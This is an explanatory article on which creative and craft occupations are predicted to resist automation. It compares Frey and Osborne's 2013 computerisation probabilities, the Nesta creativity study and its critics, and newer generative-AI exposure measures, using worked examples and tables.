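# Creative and Craft Occupations Predicted to Resist Automation, and What the Evidence Says

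## What it means for an occupation to resist automation

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. Forecasters have long expected it to reach creative and craft occupations last. People in creative occupations mainly produce original work, such as designs, writing, art or software. People in craft occupations, such as potters, weavers, tailors and cabinetmakers, make physical objects largely by hand. Software can now write programs, draw illustrations and draft advertising copy. The best-known forecasts were made before it could do these things, so it is again unclear which of these occupations will last.

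Some young workers are already choosing careers they think AI is less likely to replace. Keon Davis was studying marketing at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when ChatGPT appeared, and he soon saw it do the outreach emails and consumer research of his summer internship. He became a schoolteacher instead. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, also cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 73 per cent of American adults under 30 said AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. The number of Americans aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships rose by 20 per cent from 2022 to 2024. It is unclear how much of this shift AI has caused, and Yoder acknowledges that researchers have little information on it. Among people aged 27 to 39 who use AI several times a week, only 22 per cent think their jobs are safe from elimination, according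 to figures from the payroll company ADP in Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026).

Official projections can show an occupation growing without accounting for AI. Skills England's *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* (2026) projects that 30 priority occupations in Britain's creative industries, including financial managers as well as designers, will grow by 27 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Programmers account for the largest gain, at 82,700 jobs. The projection incorporates the government's target for investment in the sector. Skills England made no adjustment for AI because it considers the evidence for its effects not yet strong, so the growth figure is not a prediction that these occupations will resist automation. It also warns that the numbers for digital occupations may be too high.

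The older optimism persists. Creative PEC's *New Research Shows AI is Increasing* (2025) analyses more than 168 million British job postings. Hasan Bakhshi, director of Creative PEC, a publicly funded research centre on the creative industries, concluded that creative occupations remain more resistant to automation than many others. The researchers found that demand for AI skills and demand for creativity tended to go together across local labour markets, and more strongly after ChatGPT's release. These findings cover the skills employers asked for up to 2024, but an employer who wants both skills in a designer may still want fewer designers than before.

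### Who counts as creative

Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) settled its list of creative occupations through a consultation in 2013. The version in DCMS's *Creative Industries Economic Estimates Methodology* has 30 occupations in nine groups. It includes librarians, sales directors and programmers as well as graphic designers, authors and musicians. The crafts group consists of smiths and forge workers, weavers and knitters, glass and ceramics makers, furniture makers, and a leftover class of other skilled trades. The list has no separate entry for tailors.

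Counting programmers as creative matters a great deal because DCMS uses the list of occupations to decide which industries are creative. The basic test is whether more than 30 per cent of an industry's jobs are in creative occupations. Computer programming passes at 55.8 per cent, but would be unlikely to if programmers did not count as creative. The same system uses a single industry, the manufacture of jewellery, to represent all crafts, and DCMS admits that this does not fully capture the sector. Skills England puts employment in the creative industries at 2.4 million in 2024, but that figure is almost no guide to employment in crafts such as cabinetmaking.

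The list of creative occupations is itself unsettled. DCMS published an updated list in June 2022, but that November it withdrew the job estimates based on it, after the national statistics office found a fault in how it had assigned survey data to occupation codes. According to DCMS's *Economic Estimates*, a technical report updated in April 2026, the department is still deciding which of the newer codes to include, and its latest release gives no employment figures for creative occupations.

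Other countries define creative occupations differently. The Australian Bureau of Statistics classifies programmers as creative but not cultural, web developers as both, and park rangers as cultural. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a category for craft artists, who "create or reproduce handmade objects for sale and exhibition" (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*). Because this definition includes reproduction, a potter who makes the same mug four hundred times is still a craft artist, so whatever protects her job from automation need not be originality.

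Much of the research on automation starts with O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. The database draws on surveys, expert interviews and job postings. Researchers typically score those tasks or abilities for what a machine could do, then combine the scores into an overall score for the occupation.

Researchers have also used O\*NET to decide which occupations count as creative. For Nesta's *Creativity versus robots*, Bakhshi, who worked at the British innovation foundation, and the Oxford academics Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 120 American occupations by hand. The label recorded whether an occupation required imagination or original ideas to create something. They then trained an algorithm on the O\*NET data to estimate the same for all 702 occupations in their study. By this measure, 21 per cent of American employment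 was highly creative. The urban theorist Richard Florida, using a broader definition, had put the figure at a third. The number of people covered by the claim that "creative jobs are safe" therefore depends heavily on how creativity is defined.

Easton and Djumalieva (2018), in *Creativity and the future of skills*, searched 35 million British job adverts from 2013 to 2017 for the word "creativity". The word was 4.3 times more important in adverts for occupations on the DCMS list than in adverts for other occupations, so the list is not arbitrary. But employers asked for creativity at similar rates when hiring florists, bakers, chefs, hairdressers and print finishers, who are not on the list, and adverts for town planners, who are on it, seldom used the word. The method works poorly for crafts because many makers are freelancers who are not recruited through adverts. Easton and Djumalieva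 had too few adverts for weavers and knitters to include them.

### Three reasons a job might stay with people

Someone who calls a potter's job safe could mean that no machine can design a pot, that no machine can throw one, or that customers want pots thrown by a person. Different evidence would disprove each claim.

The usual framework for thinking about what machines can do comes from the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane. As *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts, they classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual, and argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks while making them more useful in non-routine ones. Under this framework, a graphic designer and a cabinetmaker building a staircase for a crooked old house should both resist automation, but for different reasons. The designer's work is mostly non-routine and cognitive,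 while the cabinetmaker's is non-routine and largely manual.

A designer's resistance to automation depends entirely on the mental work. Nesta's *Why the UK needs one million new creative jobs by 2030*, which carried the 2015 forecast that 87 per cent of highly creative workers faced little or no risk, argued that machines do well when someone can specify the problem in advance and measure the result, but do poorly on interpretive tasks whose end product nobody has fully specified. That was a sensible description of the software of the time, but a language model can turn a vague request into a finished page, which is the kind of task the argument said would be hard for machines.

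Cabinetmakers are protected because their work is physical, and better language models do not change that. But the protection is limited, since factories have made furniture, cloth and crockery for generations. People still make these things by hand when the piece is too irregular for a factory or the buyer wants it handmade.

The economists' scheme sorts tasks by their nature and doesn't account for who the buyer wants to do them. Yet the buyer's preference is the only one of the three reasons that could still hold if a machine's work were just as good. It matters only when the buyer knows and cares who did the work. Someone who commissions a wedding ring from a goldsmith may well do both, but few people who see a logo on a van will wonder who drew it.

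People often conflate the reasons an occupation might resist automation. Davis said of building trust with his pupils that "stuff like that cannot be automated." He might have meant that software could not do it, or that parents and children would not accept software doing it. The next model could make the first claim false, but the second depends on what families want.

### What can happen to a job short of its disappearance

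"Resist" is equally ambiguous about outcomes. Researchers measure at least four, which headlines regularly confuse: how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, whether jobs disappear, how pay changes, and whether employers still hire beginners.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers have published many exposure scores, but a high score does not mean that jobs will disappear. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. For example, illustrators at a studio become exposed when software can draw backgrounds. The studio may or may not buy the software. If it does, the software draws the backgrounds and the illustrators spend their days on characters. The owner has to decide whether the studio still needs as many illustrators only after that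 change, and the process can stop at any stage.

The owner's decision depends on two opposing forces, which the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in 2018. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises them. A displacement effect lowers the demand for labour as machines take over tasks, and a productivity effect raises it as output grows and new tasks appear that people do better. Either effect can be larger. In later work on industrial robots in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. A factory robot is a poor model for software that writes or draws, but the result is a reminder that people who keep their jobs can still lose income, which a count of jobs would miss.

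The clearest effect of AI so far has been on beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

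The 19 per cent is a difference between two groups, and it does not mean that a fifth of young developers lost their jobs. A firm can produce such a gap without dismissing anybody, by leaving junior posts empty. Yoder notes that some economists suspect many of the layoffs companies blame on AI are really a correction after too much hiring in the pandemic. Over-hiring may be a good explanation for those layoffs, but it is a less convincing one for the gap among young workers, which persists after controls for shocks to particular industries and firms.

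Total employment figures can almost completely hide job losses among young workers. According to Skills England, under-25s hold 6 per cent of jobs in Britain's creative industries, so halving their number would reduce total employment there by only 3 per cent. Design might therefore be a safer trade for a 45-year-old designer than for a school-leaver who hopes to become one.

### How customers decide whether faster work means less work

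A hypothetical designer spends ten hours on each logo and sells ten a month, so she works 100 hours. New software halves the time each logo takes, and she halves her price to match. Her orders must then double to 20 for her hours to stay the same. If orders triple to 30, she works 150 hours, and if they rise by only half, to 15, she works 75.

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies orders by 2 to the power *e*. Each logo takes half as long, so this multiplies total hours by 2 to the power (*e* − 1). Total hours therefore grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Tripled orders imply an elasticity of about 1.6, and a 50% increase in orders implies about 0.6.

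The calculation assumes that the price falls and that every logo still needs a designer, but either assumption can fail in a real market. If the designer keeps her old price, orders stay at ten and her hours halve, though she earns twice as much per hour until a competitor undercuts her. If café owners can get good enough logos directly from the software, her orders can fall to zero even if the total number of logos triples.

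Demand also depends on customers' incomes. Suppose her prices stay the same and her customers' incomes rise by 10 per cent. If they spend 20 per cent more on logos, the income elasticity of demand is 2, and logos take up a larger share of their budgets. If they spend only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and she earns more than before but receives a smaller share of their spending.

For a potter, income elasticity may matter more than it does for the designer. Her bowls take as long to make as before, so she has no cost savings to pass on to buyers. As factory bowls get cheaper, hers become relatively more expensive, and she will lose some buyers. The rest have more money to spare because other goods have become cheaper, and her living depends on how much of it they spend on handmade bowls.

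## The view that creativity is hard to automate

Many people expect creative work to last because they think a machine cannot tell whether an idea is any good. The best-known version of this view is in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They argued that, with enough data, computers could take over almost any task that did not require an ability machines lack. They identified three such abilities, or bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

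Frey and Osborne's account of creativity draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who defined it as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are both novel and valuable. They thought novelty was easy to automate but value was hard. A program called AARON had already produced thousands of line drawings, which galleries around the world had exhibited, and David Cope's EMI software wrote music in the style of particular composers. But to write a subtle joke, a program would need roughly a person's knowledge of the world and a way to check that the joke was subtle. Someone would have to define what people value clearly enough to put it into code, yet people disagree about that, and their tastes change over time and differ between cultures. Frey and Osborne therefore thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades.

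For craft occupations, the most important bottleneck is perception and manipulation. Robots in 2013 struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered space, to handle irregular ones, and to recover after dropping something. Frey and Osborne did not expect engineers to solve these problems fully within ten or twenty years, but they expected this bottleneck to be overcome before the creative one. They also pointed out that firms can often avoid these problems by redesigning the work. Kiva Systems, for example, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could always determine their location. Much earlier, factories had similarly split artisans' work into steps simple enough for unskilled workers.

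In *Creativity vs. Robots*, the full report of the Nesta study, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) argued that creative work tends to involve all three bottlenecks. A film set, for example, is cramped and full of irregular objects. Nobody can quantify how good the finished film is. Someone also has to keep the performers and technicians cooperating, because they all have to do at least a passable job at the same time. On this view, better computers make creative people more productive without replacing them, as when musicians learned to try out ideas on synthesisers.

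### How 70 judgements became 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's O\*NET description and judged whether existing computer-controlled equipment could do its tasks, given plenty of data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and a 0 otherwise. Surgeons and fashion designers got a 0, while sewing machine operators and technical writers got a 1.

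They then picked nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often a job involves working in cramped or awkward positions. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts. For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

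Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It combines an occupation's nine ratings into a single score, *f*, and converts the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. The classifier can also learn that one variable matters only when another is high. Frey and Osborne ran it on all 702 occupations and called the result the probability of computerisation. This estimates how likely an occupation is to become technically automatable, so a probability of 0.48 does not mean 48 per cent of the jobs will disappear. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey said their study "wasn't even a prediction", because it did not estimate how quickly automation would happen. In 2013, however, they had suggested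 "perhaps a decade or two" for the occupations most at risk.

They counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk and one below 0.3 as low risk. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American employment, the figure that made the study famous. These are Frey and Osborne's probabilities for some creative and craft occupations, and for models:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Risk |
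|---|---|---|
| Craft artists | 0.035 | Low |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | Low |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | Low |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 | Low |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | Low |
| Software developers, systems software | 0.13 | Low |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Medium |
| Tailors, dressmakers and custom sewers | 0.84 | High |
| Cabinetmakers and bench carpenters | 0.92 | High |
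| Models, including fashion models | 0.98 | High |

None of these occupations was among the 70 that the researchers labelled, so every figure in the table is an extrapolation by the classifier.

Frey and Osborne's figures for software seem inconsistent with the text of the same paper. Their classifier gave application developers the same probability of automation as painters and sculptors, but they wrote that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". They added that algorithms might eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification, which closely describes what language models later did.

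The 0.98 estimate for models has a different weakness, in that none of the nine variables measures whether customers want a person. A fashion model's job presumably scored low on originality, negotiation and care. Those scores may be evidence about whether a machine could produce a picture of someone in a coat, but not about whether a fashion house would want that picture.

### Why tailors scored so much worse than artists

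This study rated some craft occupations as very likely to be automated, so people who cite it as evidence that creative and craft occupations are both safe have misread it. It gave craft artists a 0.035 probability of automation and cabinetmakers 0.92, although both may spend the day shaping wood by hand. Jewellers were at 0.95 and hand sewers at 0.99, but makers of clothing patterns were at 0.0049, the 26th lowest of the 702 occupations. It is hard to see why making patterns for clothes should be so much safer from automation than sewing the clothes.

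On a scale of 0 to 100, occupations at low risk of automation averaged 51 for originality, while high-risk ones averaged 32. For manual dexterity, low-risk occupations averaged 22 and high-risk ones 36. These averages suggest that the occupations requiring the most dexterity tended to get the highest risk scores, even though dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, traced the problem to the original labels. The occupations the researchers had labelled automatable needed about as much dexterity as those they had labelled safe. When Coelli and Borland fitted a simpler model that held the other variables constant, manual dexterity lowered the chance of an automatable label, but finger dexterity raised it. Jobs that need skilled hands also tend to score low on the creative and social variables, which probably raised the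 tailors' predicted risk of automation.

Coelli and Borland also questioned whether the method accounts for bottlenecks. If a machine cannot do one essential part of a job, it cannot do the job, however easy the rest is. A tailor whose dexterity no robot can match should therefore be safe from automation even if her work needs little originality or persuasion. But the classifier weighs all nine variables together, and it is unclear whether it can treat a single one as decisive. Its high scores for tailors and cabinetmakers are thus poor evidence that robots will soon do their work, though they are not evidence that these jobs are safe.

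### How safe the Nesta study found creative jobs

The Nesta study compared the 2013 automation probabilities with its own scores for how creative each occupation was. Bakhshi and colleagues labelled 120 occupations by hand. They labelled 59 as creative because these matched entries on the DCMS list, and chose the other 61 as clear cases of uncreative work. Highly creative occupations, those with more than a 0.7 probability of being creative, made up 24 per cent of employment in Britain and 21 per cent in the United States. In these occupations, 87 per cent of workers in Britain and 86 per cent in the United States were at low or no risk of automation, and none were at high risk.

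Bakhshi and colleagues took this as support for the idea that creativity is a bottleneck, but the support is weaker than it looks because the two sets of scores share inputs. A high rating for originality helped an occupation count as safe in 2013 and as creative in 2015. If the first panel of judges was wrong about originality, the same error would affect the second study.

The result also depends on which occupations count as creative. Nesta reported that the 30 occupations on the DCMS list had an average automation probability of 0.29, just inside the low-risk band.

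Bakhshi and colleagues were more cautious about craft. They warned that industrial robots with machine vision and precise movement were getting cheaper and might affect making and craft activities, though elsewhere they cited the sociologist Richard Sennett on how difficult it is to automate skilled handwork. Their figures for whole industries are also mixed. Jewellery manufacture, the one industry that represents crafts in the DCMS statistics, had a risk of 67.5 per cent, while the manufacture of household and ornamental ceramics had a risk of 23 per cent. Neither figure deserves much weight because, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledged, British occupation codes mix studio makers with factory workers. British smiths, for example, were given the scores of American forging machine operators.

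A low risk score can be misleading, as the one for translators shows. The study put the risk for the translation and interpretation industry at 5.8 per cent, one of the lowest figures for any creative industry. Two years earlier, Frey and Osborne had given interpreters and translators a probability of 0.38. The most likely reason for the gap is that the British classification puts translators in the same occupation as authors and writers, who had much lower scores. Free translation software had been available online for years by 2015, so the lower figure was doubtful even then.

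### The judges behind the model

Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on half of the 70 labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. On average, given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, the classifier scored the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time. This is a good result, but it measures how well the classifier agreed with the people who labelled the occupations. Frey and Osborne accepted that nobody could know whether an occupation was automatable until someone had automated it.

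The classifier's estimate could differ from the judges' label for an occupation. The judges thought waiters were safe from automation, but the classifier gave them a 0.94 probability of being automated because their work resembled that of occupations labelled automatable. Osborne and Frey felt vindicated when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016, though one chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation.

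The classifier could not correct a belief that ran through all the labels. Coelli and Borland found that occupations labelled automatable rated about a point lower for originality, on a scale where the average was 2.8. The classifier learned this pattern and extended it to painters, authors and designers. If the panel had believed machines were good at original work, it would have produced different labels, and the classifier could have reproduced those just as accurately.

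The judges labelled 37 of the 70 occupations fully automatable, including accountants, whose O\*NET description involves giving advice as well as examining records. Coelli and Borland suspected that technology experts tend to overestimate what technology will do. If so, the judges' view that fashion designers were safe is more notable.

Their main argument has nonetheless held up poorly. They assumed that someone would have to spell out what makes a picture or a joke good before a machine could try to produce one. Today's image and language models learn from vast collections of human work and from people's ratings of their output, so nobody has to write the rules down. The argument is still partly right, because a client's taste may differ from the average taste in the training data. Someone still has to decide which of twenty logos suits a café, though choosing one takes much less time than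 drawing all twenty.

Employment data offer only a limited test of these predictions. Coelli and Borland compared the predicted probabilities of automation with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability of 0. After they controlled for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The distinction between routine and non-routine work, which economists had already used for a decade when the probabilities were published, predicted employment changes better. The data end before generative AI arrived, so they cannot show whether creative workers are safe from it.

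Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) disputed the 47 per cent figure itself in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, arguing that even high-risk occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They allowed for differences in what individual workers do and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk. Osborne and Frey replied that one truck driver's tasks are much like another's, and that firms simplify tasks to suit new machines. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, concluded that much of the disagreement between such studies comes from the choice of statistical model rather than from controlling for tasks. The dispute matters more to cabinetmakers and tailors than to designers, because Frey and Osborne had already rated designers as safe.

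### What Frey and Osborne changed in 2023

Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne reconsidered it in a paper on generative AI, which the Oxford Martin School, their research institute, summarised before publication. They conceded that the technology had widened the range of work machines could do. Frey's new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it. They also thought AI would make many jobs easier for less skilled people, for instance by turning a poor writer into an average one. Creative professionals might therefore face more competition and lower wages, and many already earned little. British musicians made an average of £16,796 a year and actors £5,091, according to the 2013 earnings figures that Bakhshi and colleagues cited.

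Frey and Osborne still believed that creative jobs were less prone to automation. They argued that models such as GPT-4 were good at recombining existing ideas but did not typically make conceptual leaps, so companies would use them for existing product lines more than for creating new kinds of work.

This was a substantial retreat from 2013, when they had described creativity partly as making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas and said the challenge was to find combinations that made sense. By 2023 they accepted that machines could do this, and argued that creative work was protected by its need for conceptual leaps. Few creative jobs require such leaps from day to day. A designer laying out a menu or a copywriter describing a sofa is recombining familiar ideas. Their 2023 judgement was also about GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed.

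The other remaining barrier to automation was the risk of mistakes. Language models sometimes invent facts, so Frey and Osborne expected firms to keep a person involved in most cases and to avoid using AI where an error would be expensive or irreversible. Osborne thought this would hold back automation in physical settings such as driving, while customer service and warehouses, where mistakes do less harm, would be automated first. This may give some protection to a developer who writes control software for aircraft, but it gives very little to an illustrator, because a client who dislikes a picture can ask for another.

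Frey's rule about remote work is also hard to reconcile with the claim that creative jobs are safer. Illustrators, copywriters and programmers can do most of their work from home and send it to clients as files, whereas a potter has to be physically present to work the clay.

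## The view that creative screen work is exposed and hand work is not

Frey suggested in 2023 that AI can potentially automate whatever people can do remotely. If so, writers, designers and programmers are at greater risk than tailors and cabinetmakers, which is nearly the opposite of what he and Osborne calculated ten years earlier. Most of the evidence for the newer view comes from exposure scores. Researchers produce these by going through the tasks in each occupation and either judging where AI could help or looking at where people already use it.

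The scores put writers and programmers near the top and most craft occupations near the bottom. The high scores are worth taking seriously because people now give this kind of work to language models every day. The low scores are less informative because nearly all of these measures are about software that produces text or code, which no one expected to do physical work such as building furniture.

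### Scoring a job task by task

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues devised the measure that several later ones build on. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. For each task that O\*NET lists for an occupation, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Image generators count as extra software.

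Suppose a designer of furniture catalogues spends 40 per cent of her time writing product descriptions, which score 1. Laying out pages takes 30 per cent and scores 0.5, arranging furniture for photographs takes 20 per cent and scores 0, and answering emails takes 10 per cent and scores 1. If each task counts in proportion to its time, her job's exposure is:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.65

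If AI exactly halved the time she spends on the three tasks it can help with, she would save 40 per cent of her working hours, so the 65 per cent figure does not mean that AI could do that share of her job.

The result also depends on how much each task counts. Eloundou and colleagues counted every task equally in some calculations, which would give the designer 0.625, and in others they counted the tasks that O\*NET calls core double. They did not weight tasks by the time spent on them. They admitted that ignoring a task's importance led to some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, presumably because a barber's paperwork counted for about as much as cutting hair.

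They also published a lower estimate, which ignores the tasks that need extra software, and an upper one, which counts them in full. The designer's job would score 0.5 on the lower estimate and 0.8 on the upper one.

Human raters gave writers and authors 0.825 on the main measure, the second-highest score of any occupation. Web and digital interface designers scored 1 on the upper estimate, which means AI with the right software could speed up all their listed tasks. On the lower estimate, poets, lyricists and creative writers had the third-highest score, 0.688. These scores contrast with Frey and Osborne's view in 2013 that a computer could not write a subtle joke.

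Graphic designers were among the five occupations whose scores varied most, perhaps because much of their work depended on image tools that raters had to imagine as add-ons. Hand work scored very low. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, including many building trades, averaged 0.04, against 0.42 for occupations with no on-the-job training.

The raters knew more about language models than about the jobs. The researchers themselves labelled the activities that plainly needed physical effort or dexterity, and the other raters had experience reviewing output from OpenAI's models. GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its labels matched the human raters' only about two-thirds of the time. All of these ratings date from 2023, when the available models were much weaker than today's.

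The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has a separate index that covers occupations worldwide. For *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) combined a survey with several rounds of expert discussion. They used the results to develop an AI assistant that could predict a score for each task in the international classification of occupations, according to a summary from Aix-Marseille University. Harrington reports in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that the index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments.

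*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) sorts exposed occupations into four gradients, from Gradient 1, the least exposed, to Gradient 4, the most. Occupations below Gradient 1 count as minimally exposed or not exposed. The paper reports that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent are in Gradient 4. Clerical and digital occupations are the most exposed.

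Craft occupations fall below all four gradients. Singulariki, a website that republishes the ILO's scores, lists an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 for *Cabinet-makers and Related Workers*. Its entries for *Handicraft Workers in Wood, Basketry and Related Materials* and *Handicraft Workers in Textile, Leather and Related Materials* list averages of 0.14 and 0.13. Essentially none of the tasks in these three occupations count as exposed.

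### Scores based on what people use AI for

Raters can be wrong about what AI is good for, so some researchers have looked at what people ask it to do. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's 332 general work activities, such as writing commercial material or programming computer systems.

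An activity contributes to an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use. The contribution is then the product of three numbers:

contribution = *w* × *c* × *s*

Here *w* is the activity's share of the occupation, based on O\*NET's ratings of how important and relevant its tasks are. The term *c* is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which it showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 30 per cent of a job, and Copilot completes the task in 80 per cent of conversations and shows it can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 50 per cent of conversations, the contribution is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. The occupation's score is the sum of these contributions over all its activities.

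The scores are low because each is the product of three fractions. Interpreters and translators had the highest, at 0.492, and writers and authors came third with 0.454. People used Copilot for activities that make up 85 per cent of a writer's work, so 0.454 greatly understates the share of that work AI can be used for. Tomlinson and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare occupations, because the numbers depend heavily on where they set the 0.05 per cent threshold.

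Graphic designers, craft artists and animators all ranked in the top 3 per cent of occupations when the ranking counted only how much of the job people used Copilot for. They dropped to the middle once the researchers took success into account, because Copilot often failed at visual design. Of 22 broad occupational groups, arts, design and media had the lowest completion rate. Copilot's poor images therefore protected these workers in 2024, but Tomlinson and colleagues warn that newer tools may succeed more often. Graphic designers would probably rank higher again if the study were repeated with current image models.

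Craft occupations can score above zero even though Copilot cannot do physical work. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated one score for what users were trying to do and another for what the AI did, then averaged the two. They removed physical tasks only from the AI's score. If people often ask Copilot how to repair a split tabletop, that can raise the score for woodworkers, even though Copilot only gives advice.

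In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, combined judgements of what AI could do with records of what people use it for. They call their measure observed exposure. They began with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues thought AI could speed up, and kept those that people used Claude for often enough at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude assists a person. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

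The catalogue designer's observed exposure might be well below her 0.65. If people use Claude to help write product descriptions and to answer emails automatically, but hardly ever for page layouts, her score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3.

Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 per cent of their work. Coverage was 33 per cent across computing and mathematical occupations, although Anthropic estimated that AI could theoretically handle 94 per cent. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders, had no observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count.

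The gap between 94 and 33 per cent shows that people were not yet using AI for everything it could do, but it exaggerates how much was left. The 94 per cent figure probably gives full weight to tasks that need extra software, since the human raters in the original study gave no occupation more than about 0.84 on the main measure. Observed exposure gives only half weight to tasks that people do together with Claude, so an occupation whose workers used Claude this way for every task would score 50 per cent.

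Each company also has data only on its own customers. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use Claude disproportionately for coding and mathematics, while ChatGPT's users do more writing. Programmers may rank first in Anthropic's measure partly because of who buys Claude, and writers might well rank higher in a similar measure from OpenAI.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has since combined several of these measures in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026. It ranked occupations on five published measures, including those from Eloundou and colleagues, Microsoft and Anthropic. It took each occupation's median rank on the three measures of what AI could do, and separately on the two based on use, then grouped occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to the technology news site TechInformed, 206 occupations, about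 a quarter of the total, are in the very high category, including web developers.

These categories are convenient for someone choosing a career, but they are less up to date than their release date suggests, because the estimates of what AI could do assume the technology of mid-2023 or earlier. Most of the five sources also leave out image and video generation, so the categories are a poor guide for illustrators. The categories only rank occupations against each other, so they would not change if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

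### Which occupations changed places

The table below sets the exposure scores beside Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of computerisation. "Group" marks an average for a wider set of occupations, such as all woodworkers instead of cabinetmakers alone. An empty cell does not mean zero. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Eloundou and colleagues | Gmyrek and colleagues | Tomlinson and colleagues | Anthropic |
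|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | | | 0.29 (group) | 0.75 |
| Software developers | 0.042 to 0.13 | | | 0.29 (group) | 0.33 (group) |
| Web developers and designers | | 1.00 (upper estimate, designers) | | 0.353 (developers) | 0.33 (group) |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | | | 0.20 (group) | |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 0.825 | | 0.454 | |
| Fine artists | 0.042 | | | 0.20 (group) | |
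| Craft artists and handicraft workers | 0.035 (craft artists) | | 0.13 to 0.14 (handicraft workers) | 0.20 (group, craft artists) | |
| Tailors | 0.84 | | 0.12 (sewing and embroidery workers) | 0.05 (group) | |
| Cabinetmakers | 0.92 | | 0.16 | 0.12 (group) | |

The ILO score in the tailors' row comes from Singulariki's *Sewing, Embroidery and Related Workers*, which covers a neighbouring occupation.

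The largest reversal is between writers and cabinetmakers. In 2013 a cabinetmaker's estimated probability of computerisation was 24 times a writer's, but on Microsoft's measure writers score nearly four times as high as woodworkers. Tailors' 2013 probability was ten times that of graphic designers, but textile and clothing workers now score a quarter as high as art and design workers.

The reversal has different causes for writers and cabinetmakers. Writers became more exposed because language models started to produce passable articles and advertising copy. The result for cabinetmakers changed because researchers measured something different. The 2013 probability covered any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, whereas exposure is mainly about language models. A cabinetmaker could be at serious risk from a machine that cuts and joins wood and still have almost no exposure to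 AI that writes, so the table doesn't show that cabinetmaking has become safer since 2013.

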